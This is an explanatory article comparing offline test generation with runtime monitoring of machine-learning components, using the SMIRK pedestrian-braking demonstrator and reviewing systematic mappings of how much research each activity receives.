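# Runtime monitoring and offline testing of machine-learning components: why checking in operation is studied less than test generation

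## What is the difference between testing a learned component and monitoring it?

A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Learned components detect pedestrians in images from car cameras, analyse medical scans and flag suspicious payments, and all of them make mistakes. Engineers can look for those mistakes by testing the component before anyone relies on it, running it on inputs they have chosen and judging its outputs. They can also attach a runtime monitor, which observes the system while it works and raises an alarm when something is or may soon be wrong.

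Software-engineering research has put more effort into testing learned components than into monitoring them. It has focused especially on test generation, which automatically produces inputs that provoke failures or exercise new behaviour. Whether this imbalance matters depends on what a monitor can do that a test cannot, and vice versa.

### From training to the road

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that they built to run in a driving simulator and published with its safety argument. Radar tracks objects in front of the car. If the car is on course to hit one within four seconds, the system sends the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector, a neural network that draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. When the detector reports a pedestrian, an anomaly detector measures how far the image departs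 from the training images, and a rule engine rejects physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

The pedestrian detector is the learned component of interest, and the two checks form a small runtime monitor that includes another neural network, the anomaly detector. SMIRK is a demonstrator that Borg and colleagues warn against ever using in a real vehicle, so its use on real roads is hypothetical.

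During training, the team controls the conditions. It scripted 4,928 scenes in which one of eight human figures crosses the road or walks along it, and 100 in which a plain shape such as a cone or a cube crosses instead. The simulator recorded ten images a second and marked the exact pixels the pedestrian occupied. Those marks are the ground truth, the correct answer for each input. There is no deadline, and a wrong output does no harm because the training procedure uses it to adjust the network.

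Offline testing runs the component before release on chosen inputs and judges its outputs. In one project, the team trained a pedestrian detector on three of eight human figures and held the rest back. Engineers who had not worked on the training then ran the final test on 208,884 images, which showed a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, as well as cubes and pyramids. They had the ground truth for every image and as much time as they wanted. In the 158,066 images where the figure or shape was within 80 metres, the detector missed 210 pedestrians, and these misses led to nothing worse than some analysis.

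In closed-loop testing, the component works inside a simulated or real system, so its outputs affect its next inputs. If the detector finds the pedestrian, the car brakes, and the next image shows the road from a slower car. Testers choose only the starting conditions, and the simulator produces the images. They also judge the result differently, by checking in the simulator whether the car hit somebody. Borg and colleagues ran 25 such scenarios with pedestrians. The detector found the pedestrian in the first possible image every time, but the car still hit two of them. In one run, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the brakes barely slowed the car before the impact. Monitoring the detector would not have helped, because it had worked correctly.

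On a real road, nobody chooses the inputs or supplies the right answers in time to act on them. At 70 kilometres per hour, the top speed in SMIRK's specification, the car covers almost two metres between one image and the next. Mistakes can now injure people in two ways. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, though the driver can still avert it by braking. Ghost braking, where the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian, can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. A monitor therefore cannot simply err on the side of raising alarms. In SMIRK, an alarm cancels the braking, so a needless alarm about a real pedestrian results in a missed pedestrian.

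### Why one wrong prediction need not be a failure

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Suppose the images used to train a car's detector contain no children in dark coats. That gap is a fault. If the detector then finds nothing in an image that shows such a child, that is an error. A failure happens only if the car then does not brake when it should, and Avižienis and colleagues note that many errors do not lead to a failure.

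Whether a service is correct depends on a specification, a precise statement of correct or safe behaviour. SMIRK has a short one for the car, which must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Nobody has written a comparable rule for which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian. *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (Felderer and Ramler, 2021) points out that learning reverses the usual order of work, because conventional developers start with the rules, whereas the training procedure looks for them in examples. Testers therefore need some other oracle, meaning whatever decides whether an output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, observes that where no automated oracle exists, a human has to decide.

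SMIRK's offline oracle divided the area shared by the detector's box and the true box by the total area the two boxes covered, and accepted the detection if the result was at least 0.5. One detection scored 0.3, probably because a single stray pixel had stretched the true box, so the test counted it as a mistake. But the detector had found the pedestrian, and braking would have been the right response if that pedestrian had been on a collision course.

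Time matters even more. SMIRK's requirements tolerate one missed image in any five, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, worked out how many misses a crash actually takes. Their case is a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 kilometres per hour, with a detector that processes ten lidar (laser range) scans a second. A tracker remembers objects from one scan to the next and drops an object only after nine misses in a row. After that, the worst case needs about half a second without braking, or five more scans. A crash thus requires at least 14 misses during an approach that lasts at most 55 scans. If the detector misses the vehicle in any one scan with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is

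$$\sum_{k=14}^{55}\binom{55}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{55-k}.$$

In uncrowded scenes, the detector missed 5.2% of the vehicles directly ahead. Salay and colleagues raised this to 6.7% to allow for sampling error and calculated a crash probability of 0.0000115, or about one in 87,000 approaches. So a detector that is wrong in roughly one scan out of twenty can still be very unlikely to cause this particular crash.

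That result depends mostly on the independence assumption, which is doubtful. Salay and colleagues concede that it fails for unusual-looking cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably miss it in every later scan. For such a car, 14 misses are hardly less likely than one. A useful monitor has to flag these persistent errors and ignore isolated ones. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) reuses the figures of nine and five, and scores monitors separately on all missed objects and on the hazardous ones, because a monitor that reacts to harmless misses keeps asking the driver to take over.

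Some failures involve no missed object. In 2018, an Uber vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit a pedestrian whom several sensors had detected. According to *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), the perception system did not classify the pedestrian consistently. If each image had been checked separately, and only for whether the detector had found something, every image could have passed.

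### What "online testing" means

The literature has no settled vocabulary for testing and monitoring. Felderer and Ramler note that software engineers use "testing" to mean running a system to reveal defects, while machine-learning researchers use it to mean measuring a trained model's accuracy on held-out data. "Online testing" is more confusing, because it sounds like a synonym for monitoring but usually means something else.

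*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, defines offline testing as testing before deployment and online testing as testing after it. Its main examples of online testing come from web services. In an A/B test, a company splits its users between the old and new versions of a model and compares how the two groups respond. A multi-armed bandit runs such a comparison for a short time and then shifts resources to the better version. The survey also lists runtime monitoring as a form of online testing, so testing and monitoring overlap under its definition.

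Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, distinguish offline from online testing by whether there is a feedback loop. Offline testing runs a network on a fixed set of images, while online testing runs it in an environment that responds to its outputs, so small steering errors can accumulate from one image to the next. Most online testing happens in simulators because testing on real roads is expensive, slow and dangerous. SMIRK's 25 simulated scenarios would count as online testing under this definition, even though no customer has used the system. Ul Haq and colleagues took their diagram of the testing process from Zhang and colleagues, which may explain how "online testing" came to mean both testing with feedback and testing after deployment. Felderer and Ramler's definition, testing a deployed component in a real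 or virtual environment, is broad enough to cover either.

An A/B test evaluates a version of the model after many people have used it. A closed-loop test shows how the system performs in a scenario written in advance. Neither raises an alarm during operation, for example when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. A literature search for "online testing" will therefore return a lot of simulation research and may miss many papers on monitors.

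### One prediction or a whole fleet

"Monitoring" has two meanings. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, a tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), deals mostly with one of them, monitors that judge each input as it arrives. An object detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there (a ghost object), or get an object's class or size wrong. The monitor has to detect these errors from indirect signs, such as a disagreement between two sensors. Cheng and colleagues stress that it also has to be quick, because the car keeps moving between the start of an error and the alarm. At SMIRK's top speed, the car travels almost ten metres before a monitor that needs five images can reach a decision.

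Companies that run learned components as a service usually use "monitoring" to mean a slower process. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications, including 36 blogs, white papers and other sources outside the academic literature. In the basic arrangement it describes, a program records a component's inputs and predictions, calculates statistics from them and alerts engineers when those statistics change. Doing this for many cars over days or weeks is fleet-level monitoring, which mainly aims to detect distribution shift, a difference between the data encountered in operation and the training data.

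Naveed and colleagues distinguish several forms of shift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, as when winter makes the camera images darker. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and right answers, which would occur if the pedestrian detector's makers decided that people on electric scooters now count as pedestrians. Label drift is a change in the predictions, as when the detector starts reporting far more pedestrians than it used to. True labels are often missing in operation, so engineers use data drift and label drift as rough proxies for a loss of accuracy.

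Shift is a property of many inputs together. A single input unlike those in the training data, such as an image of a pedestrian in a carnival costume, is an out-of-distribution input, and per-case monitors look for these. Neither kind of monitor replaces the other. Fleet statistics can show that the past fortnight's images are darker than the training images, so engineers can collect new data and retrain the detector, but the statistics can't stop a car when it meets an unusual input. A per-case monitor could stop the car, but it might accept every image as the season gradually gets darker, because no single image looks unusual.

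### Why engineers need both

Testing can cover only a sample of the situations a system will meet in operation. To test SMIRK, Borg and colleagues divided the pedestrian's appearance, position, distance, speed and direction, together with the speed of the car, into a few classes each. Of the 2,430 possible combinations, they ran 25, chosen so that every pair of classes occurred at least once. All of these scenarios took place in clear daylight, on a country road with no other traffic and a single pedestrian. None of the tests included two people walking a dog at dusk, whom a car in everyday use will meet sooner or later. Only a mechanism that is running at that moment can respond to them. Zhang and colleagues likewise observe that test data in general usually fails to represent future data.

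Monitoring is not necessarily a substitute for testing. Engineers can repair a weakness they find before release, whereas a monitor can at best trigger a simpler, more trusted fallback behaviour. Felderer and Ramler remark that "testing in production" is almost a contradiction in terms for systems that can injure people, because developers must either remove defects before deployment or have a way to handle them safely afterwards.

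Monitors also need testing. A monitor's detection rate is the share of real failures in which it raises an alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it does. Engineers can calculate both only when the right answers are known, which in practice means on recorded or simulated data. Borg and colleagues repeated their offline test with the anomaly detector switched on. In the images within 80 metres, false detections fell from 330 to 23, and missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972. SMIRK still met its targets. The monitor removed 93% of the false detections but also rejected about 1.8% of the correct ones. It could not have prevented any of the original 210 misses, because SMIRK runs it only after the detector has reported a pedestrian.

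## How large is the research gap, and how much depends on the counting?

The best evidence on what researchers study comes from systematic mappings, in which reviewers search databases with a fixed list of terms, keep the papers that meet written criteria, and count how many fall into each category. The counts depend heavily on the search terms, and reviewers in this field have tended to search for either testing or monitoring.

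### The 2020 baseline

*Testing Machine Learning based Systems* (2020), by Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues, maps the early research on testing systems with learned components. On 27 February 2019, the team searched the research database Scopus and the preprint server arXiv. Filters for language, subject and venue left 1,175 candidates. Two reviewers judged each candidate, and 47 papers passed a final, stricter check. The team then followed citations to and from those papers and added 23 more, for a total of 70.

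Of the 70 papers, 48 describe how they generate test inputs. Only eight address online monitoring, Riccio and colleagues' term for checking inputs while the system is in use. Six of the eight use anomaly detection to recognise situations the system was not prepared for, and the other two estimate the risk or probability of a failure during operation. That looks like six papers on test generation for every paper on monitoring.

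The ratio is misleading because the two numbers measure different things. The 48 papers use test generation as a technique, whatever their subject, while the eight have monitoring as their subject. When Riccio and colleagues sorted all 70 papers by the problem they address, test generation was not one of the 11 categories. The largest were the oracle problem (13 papers) and adequacy criteria (12), which measure whether a set of tests is thorough enough. Monitoring tied with faults and debugging at eight, and regression testing, which checks that a new version still handles what the old one did, had five.

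A paper can also count as both monitoring and test generation. DeepRoad, a framework for autonomous driving, generates test inputs and validates incoming ones. Riccio and colleagues listed it among the eight monitoring papers and among those that produce test inputs.

It is fairer to compare papers by what they produced. Of the 55 papers that produced something for testers to use, 33 produced test inputs and 12 produced oracles, which are used to decide whether the resulting outputs are right. Both counts classify papers by the same criterion, so they show that test generation dominated research on testing itself.

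### What the search left out

The search returned only papers that contained at least one of these testing terms: "testing", "quality assurance", "quality assessment", "oracle", "mutation", "fuzzing" or "symbolic execution". The list did not include "monitoring", "runtime" or "anomaly detection". On Scopus, the search covered only titles, abstracts and keywords, so it missed any paper on a runtime monitor that did not use a testing term there.

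The venue filter was even more restrictive. Requiring the word "software" in the name of the journal or conference cut the Scopus results from 25,082 papers to 1,035, about 4% of them. On arXiv, the team kept only papers in the software-engineering category. These filters make sense for a study of software-engineering research, but they remove most papers from machine-learning conferences, where much of the work on out-of-distribution inputs appears.

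By following citations, Riccio and colleagues found 23 more papers they considered relevant. None had appeared in the database results, so the database search had missed at least a third of the papers that belonged in the mapping. But a citation search that starts from testing papers leads mostly to other testing papers, and every added paper still had to propose a way to test a learned system or help with testing it. In the final check, the reviewers also removed six papers because they proposed verification rather than testing techniques.

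The figure of eight therefore almost certainly undercounts monitoring research. The figure of 48 is probably also too low, but by less, because the search was designed to find that kind of paper.

Sherin, Khan and Iqbal (2019) reviewed much the same literature up to January 2019 in *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs*. They started with 1,654 papers and kept 37, about half as many as Riccio and colleagues kept from almost the same period, which shows how much totals can vary between two careful teams. None of their 14 research questions concerns monitoring, so their mapping cannot be used to compare the amount of research on monitoring and testing.

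### Searching for monitoring instead

The 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues has the opposite bias, because they searched six databases for work on monitoring learned systems and excluded papers about testing. The search returned 9,147 results, and they kept 136 sources, including 100 formal publications and 36 items of grey literature. That is almost twice as many as Riccio and colleagues collected, but it does not mean monitoring is the larger field. The search ran until early 2025, six years later than Riccio and colleagues' search, and publications on monitoring had been rising since 2019.

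Preprints are the largest group in the grey literature, making up about 9% of all 136 sources, followed by websites, blogs and tool documentation. The grey and formal literature differ in their aims. Naveed and colleagues found that declining model performance was a motive more often in the grey literature (28%) than in the formal literature (13%), while safety violations were a motive more often in the formal literature (17% against 8%). Eleven grey sources aimed to provide a monitoring platform, compared with one formal source.

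The monitored aspects differ in the same way. Data drift made up 26% of them in the grey literature and 18% in the formal literature, and operational measures such as response time were also more common in grey sources. Safety and robustness were more common in formal publications, and privacy, trust and sustainability appeared only there. Cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment such as a car, were by far the most common application area in the formal literature, with 26 of the 100 publications.

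So the 136 sources include both fleet-level and per-case monitoring. Only some of them cover per-case monitoring, which is closer to the online monitoring that Riccio and colleagues counted.

Naveed and colleagues also excluded many papers that presented only a new method for detecting drift or out-of-distribution inputs, because those papers did not connect the method to a wider monitoring process. For example, a machine-learning conference paper that proposes a better anomaly detector for camera images would be missing from the Scopus results in the 2020 mapping because of the venue filter, and from the 2025 review because of the rule about detection methods. SMIRK's own monitor relies on such a detector. Neither review measures the size of this literature, so the totals for monitoring are minimum figures. Adding the missing papers would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

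A more recent review by largely the same team, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the criteria matter. It included only approaches that practitioners had developed or used, or that came with evidence of real deployment. Results from benchmarks or simulations were not enough. The team limited the scope to keep it manageable, describing the wider monitoring literature as "vast". They also included work on large language models, which the 2025 review had excluded.

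The total fell to 94 sources in the 2026 review, and the mix was almost reversed, with 37 academic sources and 57 grey ones. Websites for monitoring tools contributed 39. Generative AI was the sole subject of 38 sources. Only one source covered monitoring on the device rather than on central servers, and it concerned learned components in safety-critical systems. Someone looking for research on monitors for cars would find 26 formal publications on cyber-physical systems in the 2025 review, but might conclude from the 2026 review that the subject barely exists. The 2026 review left out most of this research because evaluation in laboratories and simulators no longer qualified.

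Vocabulary adds to the uncertainty. The 2026 search string contains "monitoring", "observability", "continuous verification", "runtime verification", "runtime analysis", "drift detection", "anomaly detection" and "out of distribution detection". Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, treat "runtime verification" and "runtime monitoring" as synonyms and note that their community has not agreed on which is correct. They also use "online field testing" for tests in the environment where a robot works. Riccio and colleagues classify the detection of out-of-distribution inputs during operation as a form of input testing, so the same mechanism can count as testing in one review and as monitoring in another.

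Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review describes 14 earlier reviews that are wholly or partly about monitoring, including some on healthcare, language processing and robot perception. Judging by these descriptions, none of the 14 compares the amount of work on monitoring with the amount on testing.

### A single search for both

A mapping of research on AI agents comes closer to a fair comparison. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, for example by making a plan, using software tools and reacting to the results. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) searched five databases for work on validating such systems. Their core query included "testing", "evaluation" and "verification" as well as "monitoring", so it could find papers on either activity. They screened 4,767 records, plus 49 candidates found by other routes, and kept 262 papers first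 made public between January 2019 and March 2026.

The team labelled each paper by the kinds of evidence or method it contributes, and a paper could have several labels. A paper counted as a benchmark paper only if it built its own scored set of tasks or its own scoring procedure. Testing a new method on someone else's benchmark did not qualify. A runtime monitor had to observe an agent at work and detect, block or contain violations during the same session. A separate label covered practices that detect drift after deployment and trigger retraining or revalidation.

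Of the 262 papers, 183 contribute benchmarks, 58 contribute runtime monitors and 11 contribute drift practices. That is about three benchmark papers for every paper with a runtime monitor. The ratio varies a great deal with the main concern of the paper, as the counts by Mirto and colleagues show:

| Main concern | Papers | Contribute a benchmark | Contribute a runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
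| Behaviour, such as success at tasks | 105 | 97 | 8 |
| Safety | 61 | 38 | 32 |
| Coordination between agents | 47 | 36 | 10 |
| Regulation and audit | 35 | 8 | 6 |
| Validity over time | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| All papers | 262 | 183 | 58 |

Benchmark papers outnumber monitor papers by 125, and papers that measure what agents can do account for 89 of that difference. Without these behavioural papers, there are 86 benchmark papers and 50 monitor papers. Among safety papers, the two counts are nearly level, especially in functional safety, which concerns harm from malfunction rather than from attackers, where 13 papers contribute benchmarks and 12 contribute monitors.

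The categories partly explain why researchers seem to neglect monitoring only where safety is not at stake. Mirto and colleagues defined the behavioural category by the measurement of capability or task success, which is what benchmarks do. Their safety category includes enforcing constraints during operation, which is what monitors do. They warn that these definitions partly build in both patterns. The totals of 183 and 58 are less affected, because moving a paper from one row of the table to another does not change them.

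One reviewer screened all the records behind those totals, and nobody checked a sample of the rejected ones, so the size of any selection bias is unknown. A second reviewer independently assigned a main concern to each of the 262 papers and agreed with the first on 226 of them, or 86%. The most common disagreement, in 12 cases, was over whether a paper was about behaviour or safety, which is the distinction that matters most here. Only one reviewer assigned the labels for benchmarks and monitors.

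The searches may also have biased the totals in opposite directions. Mirto and colleagues searched IEEE Xplore, a database of engineering publications, with a broader query that had extra terms such as "monitoring", "drift" and "runtime", which would tend to bring in more work on monitors. An additional arXiv query combined "LLM agent" with "evaluation", which would favour benchmarks. These two queries supplied more than two-thirds of the records. When the team removed the papers found only through IEEE Xplore, the share of safety papers with a runtime monitor fell from 52% to 43%, while the share of behavioural papers with benchmarks stayed at about 93%. Including IEEE Xplore had made monitoring look somewhat more common in safety research, and a more even search might have produced a wider gap. The team could not measure the opposite bias because they reached the main machine-learning conferences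 only indirectly.

About 80% of the papers date from 2025 or later, and behavioural work makes up 44% of these, up from 26% of the earlier papers. Mirto and colleagues attribute the dominance of behavioural work largely to the recent growth in evaluating agents based on language models. We can infer little about pedestrian detectors from that growth, and the mapping excluded papers on vision or prediction alone unless the component was part of a system that acts.

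### Where the gap is real

For AI agents, the gap is probably real. A single search covered both testing and monitoring, and a modest number of misclassified papers could not explain a three-to-one difference. However, the gap is mainly between measuring capability and monitoring, and benchmarking is not the same as test generation, since many benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks written by hand. The agent mapping therefore supports the claim that researchers do more testing than monitoring, but not the narrower claim that automatic test generation is the reason.

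The evidence is weaker for perception components such as SMIRK's pedestrian detector. Riccio and colleagues show that software engineers who studied testing concentrated on producing inputs. Their count of eight monitoring papers is much weaker evidence of how much monitoring research exists, because they did not search for it and largely excluded the venues where much of it appears. Some of the apparent gap arises because software-engineering researchers generate tests, while machine-learning researchers publish detectors for unusual inputs without calling them monitors. The size of the gap across both fields combined is unknown. A fair count would need one set of search terms for both activities, the same venues and years, and a rule for papers that belong to both.

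The shortage of evidence from real use is easier to establish because it does not depend on comparing two literatures. In the 2026 review of production systems, Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, all of which had passed a filter designed to select for practical use. Of these, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had an offline or controlled one, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live operation.

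Like monitoring research, testing research is rarely evaluated in industry. Only eight of the 70 papers (11%) in the 2020 mapping included an evaluation on a company's own systems. In the 2025 monitoring review, 18 of 136 sources (13%) reported industrial evaluations or studies with practitioners. The second category is broader because it includes interviews and surveys, so the small difference does not show that monitoring research is closer to industrial practice. By this rough measure, the two fields are about equally far from practice, even though testing may have produced many more papers.

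Paper counts also don't measure quality. Mirto and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies they included, and they caution against treating a high count as a sign that a method is mature or a low count as a sign that it is weak. The 2026 production review counts a vendor's website and a journal article as one source each, and it leaves out any monitor that a carmaker runs in every vehicle but never describes publicly.

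## How does test generation work, and what can it not show?

Test generation dominates software engineers' research on testing machine-learning components. The tester takes an input with a known right answer and changes it in a way that should either preserve the answer or alter it predictably. If the component gets the changed input wrong, the tester has found a mistake without labeling a new input.

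### The loop

Suppose a tester has an image of a child at the roadside, labelled with the correct box around the child, and SMIRK's pedestrian detector finds the child. A program adds light rain to the image, runs the detector again and compares the new box with the label. If the detector still succeeds, the program makes the rain heavier or tries fog. It keeps the most promising altered images as starting points for further changes, and repeats the process until it has found enough mistakes or run out of time. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) uses a loop of this kind with rain, fog, blur and changes in brightness and contrast. It starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, because the others have already revealed a mistake.

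A single label can serve many tests. If the program applies rain, fog, blur and darkness to the image of the child at five strengths each, it produces 20 more tests with the same right answer. Mirroring all 21 images gives another 21, in which the correct box moves to the opposite side, for a total of 42 tests from one label. But they all show the same child in the same pose at the same distance, so they reveal little about how the detector handles other people.

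The loop also works for closed-loop testing, where the program changes a scenario's starting conditions, such as the pedestrian's position or the car's speed, instead of an image.

### Where the right answers come from

The rain test relies on a metamorphic relation, a known relation between the correct outputs for two related inputs. Rain does not move the child, so the box should stay where it was. Ul Haq and colleagues describe several tools that apply this idea to networks that steer a car from camera images. DeepTest rotates and rescales road images or adds fog and rain, on the assumption that the correct steering angle stays the same. DeepRoad uses a generative model to show the same road in different weather.

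A metamorphic relation can work without a label, because the program can compare the detector's two outputs with each other. However, this comparison doesn't catch consistent mistakes. If the detector misses the child in both the dry image and the rainy one, the outputs agree and the test passes.

Another option is to compare models. DeepXplore, a 2017 tool, looks for images on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. At least one of the networks must be wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. This method also misses mistakes that all the networks make. If none of the training sets contained children in dark coats, the networks may all overlook such a child.

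A simulator can check the outputs automatically, as it did for SMIRK, because it tracks where the pedestrian is and whether the car hits anyone. Ul Haq and colleagues consider this a major advantage of simulation, since people often have to label real recordings by hand.

### How the program decides what to try next

Random changes waste a lot of effort on a good detector, because it handles most of them correctly. Many generators therefore use a fitness function, a score that shows how close each test came to causing a mistake. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, use the difference between the network's confidence in the right class and its highest confidence in any other class:

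$$\text{fitness}(x)=c_{\text{right}}(x)-\max_{i\neq\text{right}}c_i(x).$$

Suppose a network gives an image 0.90 for "pedestrian" and 0.08 for "cyclist", its second choice. The fitness is the difference, 0.82. If a change to the image brings these values to 0.55 and 0.40, the fitness falls to 0.15. The network's answer is still right, but the program keeps the image because it is closer to a mistake. If a further change gives 0.44 and 0.51, the fitness is −0.07, and the network has misclassified the pedestrian. Maryam and colleagues search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the candidates with the lowest fitness, combines pairs of them and adds random variation. When the lowest fitness stops falling, the algorithm doubles the size of the changes.

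For a driving scenario, the score can be the time to collision, which is the distance to the pedestrian divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car that approaches a stationary pedestrian at 16 metres per second from 20 metres away has 1.25 seconds left. The program records the smallest value in each run and builds new scenarios from the runs with the lowest values. A low value alone does not prove that the detector is at fault. SMIRK, for example, detected two simulated pedestrians but still hit them.

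Coverage-guided fuzzing uses a different score. Fuzzing means running software on large numbers of altered inputs, and coverage measures how much of the software those inputs have exercised. For conventional programs, a common measure is the share of statements that have run at least once. DeepXplore introduced an equivalent for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output has exceeded a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Here is an invented example with five neurons and a threshold of 0.5:

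| Test image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| With rain | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Darker | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The rainy image activates neuron 2 for the first time, so the program keeps it as a starting point for more changes. The darker image activates no new neurons, so the program drops it. With a threshold of 0.75, all three images together would cover only neuron 1, or 20% of the neurons. The table doesn't show whether the detector found the pedestrian, so the program has to check that separately.

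Generative models can change the content of a scene, whereas weather effects and blur do not. These models learn a compressed description of the images in a training set and can turn any such description into a picture, so a small change to the description can alter a figure's pose or clothing. Maryam and colleagues compared three kinds of model on five image-classification tasks. Simpler models were good enough for handwritten digits, but on complex photographs, diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise, produced up to 80% more usable tests. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes diffusion models that generate whole driving scenarios, including one called RADE that creates vehicle movements for a requested level of risk.

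### Artificial inputs can mislead the tester

If the added fog is so thick that nobody could see the child, a detector that reports nothing has done as well as anyone could. The program still counts this as a mistake because it uses the label from before the fog was added.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often this assumption fails. They ran five generators on image classifiers and asked 220 people to label the resulting images, with two people for each image. The classifier under test had given every image a different label from the original. For photographs of house numbers, people recognised most of the generated images as digits, but on average only 38% of those still showed the original digit. For two of the generators, the figure was 9%. Most of the reported mistakes on house numbers were therefore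 not valid as reported, and the classifier may have been right, for example if it read a 1 in an image that had originally shown a 5. The original label still applied more often in the other two tasks, to at least 54% of the recognisable images for handwritten digits and at least 83% for everyday photographs. The samples were small, with 100 images per generator for each digit task and 20 for the everyday photographs.

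Automatic validity checks help only partly. Riccio and Tonella tried two anomaly detectors, similar to the one in SMIRK's monitor, that were trained on the same images as the classifier. The detectors agreed with people about whether an image was valid 78% of the time. They rejected almost all of one generator's black-and-white house numbers, although people accepted 61% of them. They accepted all of another generator's everyday "photographs", although people judged that 40% of them showed no real object.

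Generated inputs have become more realistic since then. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), people watched videos of cars and pedestrians avoiding collisions. The 44 viewers included in the analysis gave similarly high ratings to generated movements and movements recorded in real traffic, and lower ratings to the default behaviour in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), driving models that process both images and language scored generated road images 4.23 on average and real ones 4.32.

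But an image that looks real to people may still affect a network differently from a photograph. Ul Haq and colleagues tested this with three steering networks trained on real images. They matched 92 simulated drives to stretches of a real recording with similar steering, and compared each network's average error on the two versions. The errors differed by no more than 2.5 degrees in about 96% of the pairs for two of the networks, Autumn and Komanda, but in only 66% for the third, Chauffeur. In all the remaining pairs, Chauffeur did worse on the simulated images. So the same simulator can be a good substitute for reality when testing one network and a poor one when testing another.

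A simulator that is too forgiving hides failures that would happen on the road, while one that is too harsh or distorts the scene leads engineers to spend time on failures that would never happen there. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compare sensor data or perception results, but only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight report whether tests passed or how often the automated system had to disengage. We therefore know much more about how closely simulated images resemble real ones than about whether a system that passes in simulation would also pass on the road.

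Different simulators can also give different results for the same driving system, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out. One way to check for this is to repeat the search in another simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) did this for a camera-based pedestrian detection system, moving both the system and an existing search method to a second commercial simulator.

### Does higher coverage find more mistakes?

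Coverage-guided testing rests on the assumption that tests that exercise more of a network's behaviour will expose more of its mistakes. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers on the approach and counted 19 empirical studies of how well it works. The results are mostly discouraging for measures based on the outputs of individual neurons.

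According to the survey, Li and colleagues found in 2019 that high-coverage tests exposed many mistakes mainly because the generators had made adversarial changes, which are small changes designed to fool the network. On natural images, they found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the rate of mistakes. In 2024, Yan and colleagues compared equal-sized test sets with different shares of adversarial images. Surprise coverage, which measures how widely the tests range from familiar to unfamiliar relative to the training data, rose with that share, but neuron-based measures did not reliably do so. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2025 that some coverage measures correlate with broken metamorphic relations, but that the correlation varies with the dataset, the relation and the number of tests.

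Neuron coverage may still help warn testers that a test set is too uniform. Yan and colleagues found that it rises as a test set includes more classes, particularly when the set starts with few. But there is little evidence that coverage improves the search for mistakes. Guo and colleagues list 36 studies that score a test generator by the mistakes it finds and only eight that examine what the coverage guidance contributes.

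The newest results from Vekariya and colleagues suggest that the choice of coverage measure affects running time more than it affects the benefit of retraining on the generated images. They tried seven measures with three ways of choosing the next image on four image collections, 84 configurations in all. The fastest measure, which mainly compares an image's internal representation with the centre of its class, took 128 minutes on average. Neuron coverage took nearly nine times as long, and the slowest measure took more than two days. But retraining produced similar benefits for all seven. On average, accuracy on altered images that the team had held back rose by 78 percentage points, while accuracy on the original test images fell by 0.4 points.

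The gain is large, but the held-back images came from the same process as the retraining images. The networks had learned to handle the rain and fog it produced, and real rain may be different. Guo and colleagues also describe work by Yang and colleagues in which retraining on images from one generator did not remove the mistakes found with another.

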